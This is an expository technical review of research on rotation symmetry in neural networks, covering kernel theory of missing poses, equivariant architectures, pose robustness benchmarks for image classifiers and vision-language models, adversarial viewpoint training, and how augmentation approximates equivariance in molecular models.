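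The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves around the ring of images, which is why Fourier analysis applies. The eigenvalue λ_k measures how strongly the kernel supports a pattern of labels that oscillates k times around the ring. λ₀ corresponds to the pattern in which all the labels are equal, and λ_N corresponds to the fastest possible oscillation, +1, −1, +1, −1, which is the true labelling.

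### The error at the missing pose

Now remove the label of A₀ and let kernel regression fill it in. The method chooses the value that makes yᵀK⁻¹y as small as possible, where y is the list of all 2N labels. Write y = t − εe, where t is the list of true labels, e has a 1 at the missing position and 0 elsewhere, and ε is the error. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives

ε = (eᵀK⁻¹t) / (eᵀK⁻¹e).

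Both parts simplify. Since t is the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_N, K⁻¹t is just t/λ_N, and the numerator is 1/λ_N. The denominator is a diagonal entry of K⁻¹. That matrix is circulant too, so its diagonal entries are all equal, and each is the average of its eigenvalues 1/λ_k. The result is what Perin and Deny call the spectral error:

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all 2N frequencies. The prediction at the missing pose is 1 − ε. A classifier that reads off the sign is right if ε is below 1 and wrong if it is above 1.

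The smallest case shows how a wrong answer arises. With only half-turns, N is 2 and there are four images: an upright cup, an upside-down cup, and a chair in the same two poses. Each image has similarity 1 to itself, b to the other pose of the same object, and a to each pose of the other object. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b. The last of these is λ_N.

| Similarity to the other object (a) | Similarity to own other pose (b) | Spectral error ε | Prediction for the upright cup (truth: +1) |
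|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.82 | +0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.82 | −0.82 |

In both rows, the training data include the upside-down cup with its correct label, and both poses of the chair. In the second row, the upright cup resembles the chair more than it resembles its own upside-down copy, so kernel regression labels it a chair. Real digits can also have this problem. Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

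### Two ways to make the error small

The formula gives two conditions for success, one of which is that the classes are well separated. Perin and Deny illustrate this with two rings of points in three-dimensional space and a Gaussian kernel, whose value falls smoothly with distance. Pulling the rings apart makes the alternating pattern of labels easier for the kernel to fit, which raises λ_N and lowers the error.

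The other condition is that the training set samples each orbit densely. A smooth kernel has eigenvalues close to zero for rapid oscillations. Adding poses to the ring adds more of these oscillations, and the inverses of their eigenvalues are huge, so the average in the denominator grows. The top eigenvalue λ_N doesn't shrink in the same way if the classes are some distance apart, so the error falls again.

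Both conditions concern distances between images. A network that meets them would get the missing pose right by interpolating from neighbouring poses that have the right label, rather than by applying a rule about rotation. The network does not learn such a rule from the complete orbit of the other class, since that class affects the formula only through how close its images lie.

Real digits don't interleave evenly, so applying the formula to them requires an approximation. Perin and Deny average K along its diagonals, which forces it to be circulant. They then compare the formula with exact kernel regression on random pairs of digits at eight angles. The two agree closely for networks with one or five hidden layers. Agreement is looser, but still good, for networks of ordinary width with standard training. For these MLP kernels, λ_N rises with the distance between the average images of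 the two orbits, a measure of their separation that can be computed directly from the pixels.

They also extend the comparison to all ten digits, with 13 images per class. The theory no longer predicts the size of the error, but the accuracy it predicts and the accuracy of a trained MLP rise together as the number of angles grows. The trained network never pulled ahead of the theory, as it should have if it had been learning rotation as a rule.

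### Convolution and the limits of the theory

The same formula covers networks with a built-in symmetry. Perin and Deny withheld one horizontal shift of a digit, with pixels that leave one side reappearing on the other. A convolutional network that ends in a fully connected layer did not generalise well to the missing shift, because its last layer treats each position separately. Replacing that layer with an average over all positions reduced the error to zero, to numerical precision. The averaging gives every shifted copy the same kernel values, so K has repeated rows and some of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. The inverses of those eigenvalues are infinite, which sends ε to zero.

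A convolutional network with averaging isn't guaranteed to be invariant to rotation, but its errors at the missing angle were remarkably low, though not zero. Perin and Deny suspect that a small filter detects similar fragments in a digit and its rotated copies. When they used filters that didn't overlap, the network misclassified some of the pairs. An architecture can therefore help with a symmetry that isn't built into it, but one has to test whether it does.

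Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built in, but this claim is broader than this evidence supports. Their theory assumes a fixed kernel, but a real network's kernel changes quickly in the first few passes over the data. They accept that networks that learn new features during training might learn a symmetry, and that other datasets, architectures or starting weights might give a different result. They also cite methods that train on pairs of images related by a known transformation, and some of these methods generalized 3D rotations to new object classes to a degree. Their formula extends to any finite group, but they leave continuous groups such as the 3D rotations to later work.

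### Training on one axis and testing on all of them

The network had trained on poses on both sides of the missing digit pose. In three dimensions, a training set can leave out nearly all rotations. *Learning SO(3) Equivariant Representations with Spherical CNNs* (Esteves, Allen-Blanchette and colleagues, 2017) tests this on ModelNet40 objects in three settings. SO(3) is the group of all 3D rotations, and z is the vertical axis.

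- In z/z, training and testing both use turns about the vertical axis.
- In SO(3)/SO(3), both use arbitrary rotations.
- In z/SO(3), training uses only turns about the vertical axis, and testing uses arbitrary rotations.

The last setting tests whether a network trained only on turns about the vertical axis can infer tilts. These turns vary only one of a 3D rotation's three angles, so a randomly chosen rotation is practically never one of them. An object lying on its side may be far from every pose in the training data. In terms of Perin and Deny's conditions, the training data sample the orbit densely along one circle and nowhere else.

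Esteves and colleagues compared classifiers that take as input point clouds, 3D grids of filled and empty cells, or several rendered views of an object. Arbitrary rotations significantly reduced accuracy, and the classifiers did not generalise to unseen rotations. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) repeats the test and adds RotationNet, which then had the best published accuracy on ModelNet40. RotationNet also failed on unseen rotations, although it combines many views of each object.

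Their own network represents an object as a function on a sphere around it. For each direction, the program records how far away the surface is and which way it faces. Rotating the object just rotates this function. To apply a filter, the program splits both the function and the filter into spherical harmonics, which are the sphere's counterpart of sine waves, and multiplies the matching coefficients. This operation is equivariant to all 3D rotations. A final average over the sphere removes the remaining dependence on orientation.

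The spherical network lost much less accuracy than the others in the z/SO(3) setting, but the loss was still noticeable. It occurred because the program stored the function on a latitude-longitude grid, whose cells are larger near the equator than near the poles. Turning the object about the vertical axis keeps each part at the same latitude, and so at the same resolution as in training, but tilting the object moves parts to cells of a different size. *Learning Equivariant Representations* reports that HEALPix, a grid of equal-area cells, improved the result on arbitrary rotations even with fewer cells (3,072 instead of 4,096).

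An ordinary convolutional network on a latitude–longitude grid has a related weakness, because sliding a filter along the lines of latitude matches only rotations of the sphere about its vertical axis. *SO(3)-Equivariant Neural Networks for Learning from Scalar and Vector Fields on Spheres* (2025) compares such a network with an equivariant one at predicting vector fields, without augmentation for either. When the input was tilted by 45 degrees, the ordinary network's prediction changed a great deal, while the equivariant network had negligible equivariance error.

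### Neurons that turn with the object

Point clouds need no grid, so a network can process them with an equivariance error limited only by rounding. *Vector Neurons* (Litany, Duan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple way to build such a network. Each neuron outputs a 3D vector instead of a single number, and a layer's output is a matrix V with one vector per row. Rotating the object multiplies V on the right by a rotation matrix R, and each type of layer has to preserve this relationship.

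Linear layers do so already. The layer computes WV, where the weights W mix whole arrows and never touch their individual coordinates, and

W(VR) = (WV)R.

The layer can't include the usual constant offset, since a fixed arrow would not turn with the object.

The nonlinearity takes more care. The standard one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to coordinates, it would leave the arrow (1, 0, 0) alone but erase (−1, 0, 0), which is the same arrow after a half-turn. Litany and colleagues instead compute two arrows from the input, a feature q and a direction k, each with its own learned weights. The output is

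q, if q · k ≥ 0, and q − (q · k / ‖k‖²) k otherwise.

In the second case, the layer removes the part of q that points against k. Both arrows turn with the object, so their dot product stays the same and the layer makes the same choice in every pose. To get an output that ignores orientation, the network computes a second matrix T that also rotates with the input, and multiplies the two:

(VR)(TR)ᵀ = VRRᵀTᵀ = VTᵀ.

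The rotation cancels. Translation is easier to deal with, as the program can subtract the object's centre before anything else.

Litany and colleagues rebuilt two of the classifiers that Zhao and colleagues had attacked, PointNet and DG-CNN, in this way. On randomly rotated shapes, they report a marked improvement over networks that rely on augmentation. It is less clear how their networks compare with other equivariant designs, because they claim the best results in the introduction but only comparable ones in the abstract. By the orbit-error proof, a classifier of this type must have the same accuracy in the z/SO(3) setting as in z/z, up to rounding.

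### Training on a quarter of the circle

In experiments on predicting physical scenes, Wang measured how much worse an ordinary network performs when its training covers only some orientations. He trained an ordinary network and one with Vector Neuron layers on a restricted range of orientations, for instance 0 to 90 degrees about one axis. He then rotated a single test set into other orientations and divided the error at the worst unseen orientation by the error within the training range. A ratio of 1 means the network predicts as well at the worst unseen orientation as it does within the training range.

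| Task | Ordinary network, no augmentation | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|
| 2D scenes | 12.7 | 1.00 |
| 3D point clouds | 17.2 | 1.00 |
| 3D scenes, rotated and shifted | 24.8 | 1.00 |
| Recorded movements of a real robot arm | 11 | 1.00 |

The first three rows are medians over five training runs. Only the ordinary network's column is informative, because the theorem guarantees that the equivariant ratios are 1. Wang treats those ratios as a check that the code is correct. He also warns that the ratio of 24.8 reflects shifts more than rotations, because the ordinary network received raw coordinates far from any in the training data, while the equivariant network subtracted the centre.

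The ordinary network lost because its training covered only part of the group, not because it lacked capacity. Augmentation over the whole group brought the ratio down to between 1.06 and 1.46. In the main experiments, the ordinary network was 4.5 to 7.4 times larger than the equivariant network and fitted the trained wedge at least as well. Wang also tried much larger ordinary networks with partial coverage, and reports that scale could at most narrow the gap in prediction error and never produced exact symmetry.

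The losses carried over to control. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block into a target pose, Wang trained five ordinary and five equivariant models and gave their predictions to a planner. With the ordinary models, the block's final angle was about 9.6 degrees further from the target at unseen orientations than at seen ones. With the equivariant models, it was one degree closer. This consistency also depends on the planner, because a planner that favours certain directions would break the symmetry.

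Wang also deliberately broke the symmetry of the simulated world. The equivariant model's error at unseen orientations rose, as expected of a model with a wrong assumption built in, but it stayed below the ordinary network's even when more than half of the symmetry was gone. These results come from a single-author preprint with experiments small enough to run on a laptop, so the size of the ratios may not carry over to larger systems.

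### ImageNet beyond 60 degrees

A much larger test gives a milder result. Li and Cheng (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*, trained image classifiers on ImageNet with augmentation that rotated images by up to about 60 degrees in either direction. They then tested the classifiers at 24 angles, spaced 15 degrees apart. Nine of these are within the trained range, and the other fifteen, from 75 to 285 degrees, are outside it.

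The baseline is Vision Mamba, which cuts an image into patches and reads them as a sequence. The paper compares it with two versions of its own design, which also reads the patches in the order they would have if the image were rotated, then combines the two readings. One version uses a half-turn and the other a quarter-turn. The design encourages equivariance but does not enforce it. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over three training runs.

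| Test angles | Vision Mamba | With half-turn reading | With quarter-turn reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the trained range (within 60°) | 71.3 | 69.8 | 70.9 |
| Outside (75° to 285°) | 52.9 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Outside, near a half-turn (120° to 240°) | 52.3 | 54.8 | 52.5 |
| Outside, near a quarter-turn (within 15° of 90° or 270°) | 53.7 | 52.5 | 56.7 |

Vision Mamba lost 18 points of accuracy outside the trained range of rotations. Cropping probably didn't cause the drop, because rotating a square image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, all outside the range, cuts off nothing, while rotating it by 45 degrees, inside the range, cuts off the most. Engstrom and colleagues had to search for the worst pose to expose most of their augmented CIFAR-10 network's errors, but outside the trained range average accuracy falls, so the errors show up without a search.

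Even so, the network classified more than half of the pictures correctly, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Some of what it learned evidently applies at any angle. This may be because texture and colour change little when a picture turns, and because some objects in ImageNet have no fixed upright pose, but Li and Cheng did not test these explanations.

Exact invariance to quarter-turns would have closed most of the gap. Every angle is within 45 degrees of a multiple of 90, so such a network would produce the same output for a picture at 105 degrees as for the same picture at 15 degrees, which training covers. But the quarter-turn version recovered only 1.3 of the 18 points. Its internal features were also far from equivariant. Their relative error, which is 0 for exact equivariance, was 0.83 in the final layer, compared with 0.98 for Vision Mamba.

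The pattern of the gains suggests that the added structure caused them. The half-turn version improved near 180 degrees and got slightly worse near 90 and 270, where a half-turn doesn't return the input to the trained range. The quarter-turn version gained most near 90 and 270. But the gains are small and come from only three training runs, and both versions process a second copy of the patches, which could account for part of the improvement.

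Li and Cheng ran a better-controlled comparison on MNIST, again training with rotations of up to 60 degrees, and with horizontal flips. Without any turned reading, their network scored 93.8% on upright digits, but averaged 62.2% over twelve rotations around the full circle and one vertical flip, with a low of 38.7%. No network could have kept its upright accuracy at every angle, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Adding the quarter-turn reading raised the average to 64.8% and the worst case to 41.8%. The half-turn reading, which takes the same amount of computation, averaged only 62.9%, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

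They also tried a version of the one-axis problem on ModelNet40, training the network on copies of each object rotated about the two horizontal axes but not the vertical one. Replacing half-turns with quarter-turns in those copies raised accuracy on objects rotated about the vertical axis by 9.0 points, while accuracy on unrotated objects changed by only 0.3 points. Adding copies rotated about the vertical axis raised accuracy by another 0.5 points. The likely reason is that quarter-turns about the horizontal axes can be combined to produce a quarter-turn about the vertical axis, while half-turns can produce only a half-turn.

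## How do vision models handle objects in unusual poses?

Engstrom and colleagues rotated photographs as flat pictures. In practice, the object often turns or the camera moves around it. Rotating a picture only moves its pixels, but turning a cup in depth, about any axis other than the camera's line of sight, hides part of its surface and reveals another.

Write R(w) for the image of an object in pose w. If the object is centred on a plain background and turns by g about the line of sight, the new image is the old one rotated:

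R(gw) = T_g R(w),

where T_g rotates the picture. No such T_g exists for a turn in depth. Consider a mug whose handle points directly away from the camera, and a beaker of the same shape with no handle. Their images are identical. After a quarter-turn about the vertical axis, the handle appears in one image and not in the other, so T_g would have to turn a single picture into two different ones.

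A network that is exactly equivariant to image rotation therefore gives no guarantee for rotation in depth, but it has less to learn. A 3D orientation takes three angles, and invariance to image rotation handles one of them. The network still has to learn the other two, which determine which side of the object faces the camera. Spherical networks and Vector Neurons avoid this difficulty because they take the 3D shape itself as input, and a rotation acts directly on that shape.

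Invariance to viewpoint is still a sensible goal, but a classifier can't always reach it. If a picture of a mug is identical to a picture of a beaker, and the two are separate classes, every classifier gets one of them wrong. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) mentions a hammerhead shark whose head is out of view and a jeep seen from below, which could be any car. So even the best possible classifier may score below 100% over all poses.

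### Thirty objects in random poses

For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, each from a different ImageNet class, and rendered them against a plain background. Six numbers defined each pose, three for rotation and three for position. The classifier Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83.2% of the renders in ordinary poses, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs, so their artificial look was not a serious obstacle.

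The program then drew all six numbers at random. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of poses. This figure exaggerates the effect of rotation, because the objects' distance from the camera also varied widely and most correct answers came from objects close to it.

In a second test, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network classified correctly and changed one pose parameter at a time. Redrawing a single rotation angle at random caused an error 69% to 83% of the time, depending on the angle. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees. Rotation evidently causes errors even when the object's distance doesn't change. Moving the object sideways or vertically caused errors less often (42% and 49% of the time). In a separate check, the network was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every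 side.

Other networks also failed on most of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence. Their error rates on these poses were 99.9% for AlexNet, 99.4% for ResNet-50 and 75.5% for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs. The AlexNet figure is less meaningful because AlexNet also got 99.7% of random poses wrong.

Gradient search had done badly on flat rotations, but it was better than random search at finding a pose that made the network predict a particular wrong label. It succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search, and estimated the gradient by slightly changing each pose parameter. Both methods started from the best pose found in an initial random search, which probably helped the gradient method avoid poor starting points.

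Alcorn and colleagues also added renders of the 30 objects in misclassified poses to AlexNet's ImageNet training data. Its error rate on those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven held-out objects from the same classes it only fell to 89.2%, because the network had mostly learned what those 30 objects look like from all sides.

### More training data and a milder test

Abbas and Deny tested 38 newer networks on 27,540 renders of 17 objects. They kept each object at a fixed distance, rotated it about one axis at a time, and used three backgrounds, two natural and one grey. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 classified with over 90% accuracy within 10 degrees of upright, so nearly all the errors at larger angles come from the change of pose.

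Every network was less accurate on unusual poses than on upright ones, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. The type of architecture and the use of labels in training made little difference, but the amount of training data made a large difference. Networks trained only on ImageNet's million or so pictures did worst, and the best was Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on 300 million.

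The amount of training data alone does not explain the Noisy Student network's lead. A smaller EfficientNet trained on the same data did no better than many networks trained on far less. The SWAG networks, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat it either. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training included rotated and sheared pictures, while SWAG's augmentation used only crops and flips.

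That augmentation made Noisy Student very robust when the whole image rotated. It was less robust when only the object rotated in the image plane against an upright background, or when the object rotated in depth. For rotation in depth, all networks were least accurate at about 90 degrees. But most of the 38 networks found rotation in depth only slightly harder than rotation in the plane, so the surfaces hidden by rotation in depth can't fully explain their failures.

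Rotating objects about all three axes at once lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than rotating them about one axis. When the objects were also shown at different sizes, the total drop was between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, the result was close to what it would be if rotation and rescaling caused errors independently. In that case, a network that is right on 90% of rotated objects and 80% of rescaled ones would be right on 72% when both change. Testing one factor at a time can therefore make a network look much safer than it would be in a real scene.

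The gap was smaller on real photographs. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, which mostly shows the same kinds of object in their usual poses. Four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on CO3D as on ImageNetV2. However, someone who walks around a chair rarely films it from below or upside down, so CO3D leaves out many of the difficult views. CO3D and ImageNetV2 also differ in ways other than pose, and such differences can affect accuracy. Accuracy was 10.4 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although both mostly show usual poses.

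### Which unfamiliar views can a network work out?

Perin and Deny's kernel theory implied that a network doesn't learn a rule about rotation from seeing other objects at every angle. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in three dimensions and found that learning partly transferred between objects.

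The networks had to tell 50 individual objects apart, for example 50 aeroplanes. The training images showed between 10 and 40 of these objects from all sides, and the others only in a narrow band of orientations, such as a full turn about one axis with slight tilts about the other two. The test images showed these partly seen objects in the missing orientations. The total number of training images stayed the same throughout.

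Accuracy on the missing orientations rose with the number of fully seen objects, but the gain was concentrated in views that looked like image rotations of familiar ones. To check this pattern, Cooper and colleagues used the fact that any 3D rotation is a turn by some angle φ about a single axis, with unit vector a. Let c be the unit vector along the camera's line of sight. For each missing orientation θ, they computed two scores:

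A(θ) = max (1 − φ/π) and E(θ) = max |c · a|,

where each maximum runs over the rotations that lead from a trained orientation to θ. A is close to 1 if θ lies a small turn away from a trained pose. E is 1 if θ is a pure image rotation of a trained pose, and 0 if every such rotation is about an axis at right angles to the line of sight. A third component covered views with a matching silhouette, such as an aeroplane from the front and from behind. A fitted combination of these scores predicted the pattern of accuracy across orientations with a correlation above 0.8 in every condition, when 40 objects were fully seen.

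In the remaining orientations, accuracy was at or below chance, which was 2% when all 50 objects came from one category. This held for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and pretraining on ImageNet didn't change the pattern. Augmenting with image rotations raised accuracy only in orientations that the networks could already partly handle. The networks almost perfectly identified objects that they had seen in every orientation during training, so the missing views weren't inherently ambiguous.

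Cooper and colleagues suggest that a neuron learns to respond to a feature, such as a type of tail fin, in many orientations of the fully seen aeroplanes, and then responds to the same feature in new orientations of a partly seen aeroplane. In support, they found that neurons' responses were more stable between trained and missing orientations where accuracy was higher. This is a correlation, and it doesn't explain why the transfer extends only to image rotations. They speculate that the reason is self-occlusion, where one part of an object hides another.

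The training set may also be partly responsible. The missing orientations appeared in training only with fully seen objects, so a network could learn that an aeroplane in such a pose is never one of the partly seen ones. That would explain accuracy below chance. The networks were also fairly small, so the results don't rule out wider transfer in larger ones.

### People and vision-language models

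Judging how many of these errors are avoidable requires knowing how well people do on the same pictures. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 people, five image classifiers and seven models that handle both images and text on the same 147 renders of 51 objects without backgrounds. For each picture, the person or model chose between the correct label and a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

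In the first round, twelve of the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern followed each picture to interrupt further visual processing. In the second round, everyone saw the same pictures again for as long as they liked.

| Person or model | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
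| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With unlimited time, people were as accurate on rotated objects as on upright ones, so the pictures contained enough information to choose the right label. The image classifiers lost over 30 points of accuracy on rotated objects, and the best of them, SWAG, scored 70.1%.

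Ollikka and colleagues used Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 to select the poses, and it had misclassified 45 of the 96 rotated pictures. This selection made the test harder for networks and exaggerates the gap between them and people, but it doesn't fully explain the gap. The five classifiers averaged 54.2% on those 45 pictures and only 80.0% on the 51 that EfficientNet had classified correctly, while people were nearly perfect on both sets.

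The Gemini models nearly matched people, but it is unclear why they did so much better than the others. GPT-4o and Claude also received the two labels along with the picture and could reconsider the picture in light of each, which an ordinary classifier can't do, so that ability alone doesn't explain Gemini's lead over them. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini on more pictures of rotated objects, or even on these particular 3D models, which were available online, but they could not check either possibility. The wording of the question also had some effect, as a different prompt lowered Gemini's score on the hardest pictures from 95% to 91%.

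Short viewing times reduced people's accuracy to about the level of the classifiers. The classifiers tended to fail on the same pictures, while people failed on others. All five classifiers labelled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, but most people recognised it from its overall shape even when they saw it for only 40 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that longer viewing lets the brain pass signals back and forth between visual areas, which a classifier that processes each image in a single forward pass cannot do.

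### Adversarial viewpoints

*ViewFool* (Dong et al., 2022) shows how an attacker who can choose the camera position could find viewpoints that cause errors without photographing the object from every angle. It fits a neural radiance field to a set of photographs. This model gives the colour and density at each point in space, so it can be used to render the object from new viewpoints. The attack then searches for a distribution of harmful viewpoints rather than a single one, which makes the errors less likely to come from a flaw in one render.

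Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, turned this attack into a training method called VIAT. It solves

min over θ of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E[L(f_θ(R(v)), yᵢ)] + λH(pᵢ) },

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, pᵢ is a distribution of viewpoints v for object i, E is the average over that distribution, R(v) is the rendered image and yᵢ is the label. H is the entropy, which rewards the attack for spreading its viewpoints out. Since the loss has several separate peaks, Ruan and colleagues represent pᵢ as a mixture of up to 15 Gaussian clusters, where ViewFool had used one.

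Directed search found many more failures than random search. Against a ResNet-50, the success rate was 64.1% with random search and 92.1% with directed search using a single cluster. Against Swin-B, a transformer, the rates were 19.9% and 74.0%.

Training used nine synthetic objects from each of 100 ImageNet classes, and testing used one other object from each class. The camera could circle the object completely, but its other angles and its position varied only within limits. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

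| Extra training images | ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50, adversarial views | ViT-B/16, ImageNet photographs | ViT-B/16, adversarial views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
| Common views | 85.8 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 46.5 |
| Random views | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| Adversarial views (VIAT) | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

As with flat rotations, random augmentation helped and training on bad poses helped more, this time with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The extra clusters contributed little, since training against ViewFool's single cluster gave 58.8% and 82.0% accuracy under the same attack. All these figures are averages over a distribution of bad viewpoints, not accuracies at the single worst one.

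VIAT's gains carried over to new objects much better than the gains from Alcorn and colleagues' training. One likely reason is that VIAT used nine objects per class instead of one. The result is compatible with Cooper and colleagues' finding that networks couldn't work out unfamiliar sides of an object, because the tasks differ. Cooper and colleagues' networks had to recognise an individual aeroplane from a side never shown in training, whereas Ruan and colleagues ask only for the class, and the back of a new sofa looks much like the backs of the sofas in the training set.

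VIAT improved accuracy on real images only slightly. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.5 to 5.5 points, depending on the class, on Objectron, a collection of videos of everyday objects, and by 1.4 points on CO3D. An extended version of the paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), adds ViewRS, a method that certifies how far the viewpoint can change without changing the predicted label.

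Ruan and colleagues also collected about 100,000 adversarial views in a benchmark, ImageNet-V+, and tested 40 pretrained models on it. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same architecture, but the best model, a large transformer pretrained to fill in hidden patches, reached only 29.4% accuracy. A much smaller transformer trained with VIAT reached 75.5%. The comparison probably overstates VIAT's advantage, since its training set appears to come from the same thousand objects as the benchmark.

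Scale has closed much of the gap on average, and nearly all of it for the Gemini models in Ollikka and colleagues' test. It had not closed the gap for adversarial viewpoints in the models of 2023. Both tests are too old to settle whether the gap persists in models released in 2025 and 2026, and the 2026 study of rotated characters covered only rotation in the image plane. Gemini's score also doesn't show how well it would handle adversarially chosen viewpoints, because the test included at most two rotated views of each object.

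## How close to exact symmetry does full augmentation come?

A fair test of augmentation uses training data that covers the whole group, because networks trained on only some orientations often do badly at the others. With full coverage, imperfect symmetry can add very little to the average loss. But a network's average loss, its raw outputs and the features it relies on can differ greatly in how symmetric they are.

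### Splitting the loss in two

For squared loss, the cost of imperfect symmetry separates exactly from the rest of the error. Take an input x with correct output y, and for each transformation g in the group define

z_g = ρ(g)⁻¹ f(gx).

This is the prediction for the transformed input, turned back to the original pose. For example, a program rotates a molecule, predicts the forces on its atoms, and rotates the forces back. An exactly equivariant network gives the same z_g for every g. For any other network, the values scatter around their average over the group, μ. If ρ(g) preserves lengths, the loss at gx is

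‖f(gx) − ρ(g)y‖² = ‖z_g − y‖² = ‖(z_g − μ) + (μ − y)‖².

Expanding the square gives two squared terms and a cross term, 2(z_g − μ)·(μ − y). The average of z_g − μ over the group is zero, so the cross term averages to zero as well. That leaves

average of ‖z_g − y‖² = ‖μ − y‖² + average of ‖z_g − μ‖².

The left side is the orbit-averaged loss, which augmentation minimises. The right side contains the loss of the orbit-averaged prediction and the variance of the predictions over the orbit. The variance is zero only if the network is equivariant on that orbit.

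Suppose the correct energy of some system is 10, and a network predicts 9, 11, 12 and 12 at the four quarter-turns. The average prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The predictions have a variance of 1.5 around that average, so the mean squared error over the four turns is 2.5. Imperfect symmetry therefore accounts for 60% of the loss.

*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) uses this percentage, computed on held-out data, to measure equivariance error. If it is 2%, a perfectly symmetric network with the same orbit-averaged predictions would have a 2% lower loss. For other convex losses, such as the cross-entropy used to train classifiers, the paper defines the symmetry part as the total loss minus the loss of the averaged prediction, a difference that can't be negative.

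A program can't try every 3D rotation, so it has to estimate the variance from a sample. Shen and colleagues found that five to ten rotations per molecule gave a stable estimate. The raw sample variance is slightly too low, because the sample average lies closer to the sampled predictions than the true average does. Multiplying by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of rotations, corrects for this.

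### Three molecular models

Shen and colleagues tracked the percentage while training three networks that are not equivariant by construction. EScAIP predicts the force on each atom of a small molecule. VoxMol removes noise from molecules stored as densities on a 3D grid. Proteína generates protein backbones from random noise by predicting how the atoms should move.

| Network | Share of loss from imperfect symmetry, early low | Share later in training |
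|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | about 0.1% | up to 0.3%, then typically under 0.1% |
| VoxMol | about 2% (down from 80%) | 5–10% at 50,000 steps |
| Proteína | 2% or less | up to about 6% at 1 million steps |

The share reached an early low within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps in all three networks. The paper's headline figure of at most 2% describes these lows, and the share later rose above it for VoxMol and Proteína. In VoxMol, the orbit-averaged prediction kept improving while the variance levelled off or fell more slowly, so the share can rise without the network becoming less symmetric. In Proteína, the share also depends on how much noise remains in the input. After a million steps, it was 0.04% on pure noise, about 6% when most of the noise was gone, and 3% when almost none was left.

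How quickly EScAIP learned the symmetry depended much more on the number of training steps than on the amount of data. The equivariance error reached its low a quarter of the way through the first pass over 950,000 molecules. When Shen and colleagues trained the model on only 500 molecules, one at a time, the error got there in the fourth pass. But with 500 or 5,000 molecules, the error on held-out molecules then grew for the rest of training.

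Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the direction where the loss curves most sharply, so it moves slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The condition number, the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest, measures how severe this problem is. After 500 steps, the condition number was about 1,000 times smaller for the symmetry part of the loss than for the rest in EScAIP, 100 times smaller in Proteína and 10 times smaller in VoxMol. These estimates cover only a subset of each network's weights.

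EScAIP is also an easy case, because its internal features are invariant to rotation by design. Only its last layer can break the symmetry. For each atom, that layer computes

F_x = Σ e_x (w_x · h), F_y = Σ e_y (w_y · h), F_z = Σ e_z (w_z · h),

where each sum runs over the atom's neighbours, e is the arrow to a neighbour, h is a list of invariant features and the w's are learned weights. If the three weight vectors are equal, the force is a sum of arrows with invariant coefficients, so it rotates with the molecule. Training only has to bring three vectors together, and Shen and colleagues prove that the equivariance error grows roughly with the square of their distance from being equal.

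VoxMol has no such built-in help. Its outputs became nearly equivariant, but its internal features did not. Shen and colleagues compared these features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The similarity between a molecule's features in two orientations was 0.64, only slightly above the 0.58 for two different molecules. Rotating the features along with the molecule before comparing them didn't raise the similarity (0.6).

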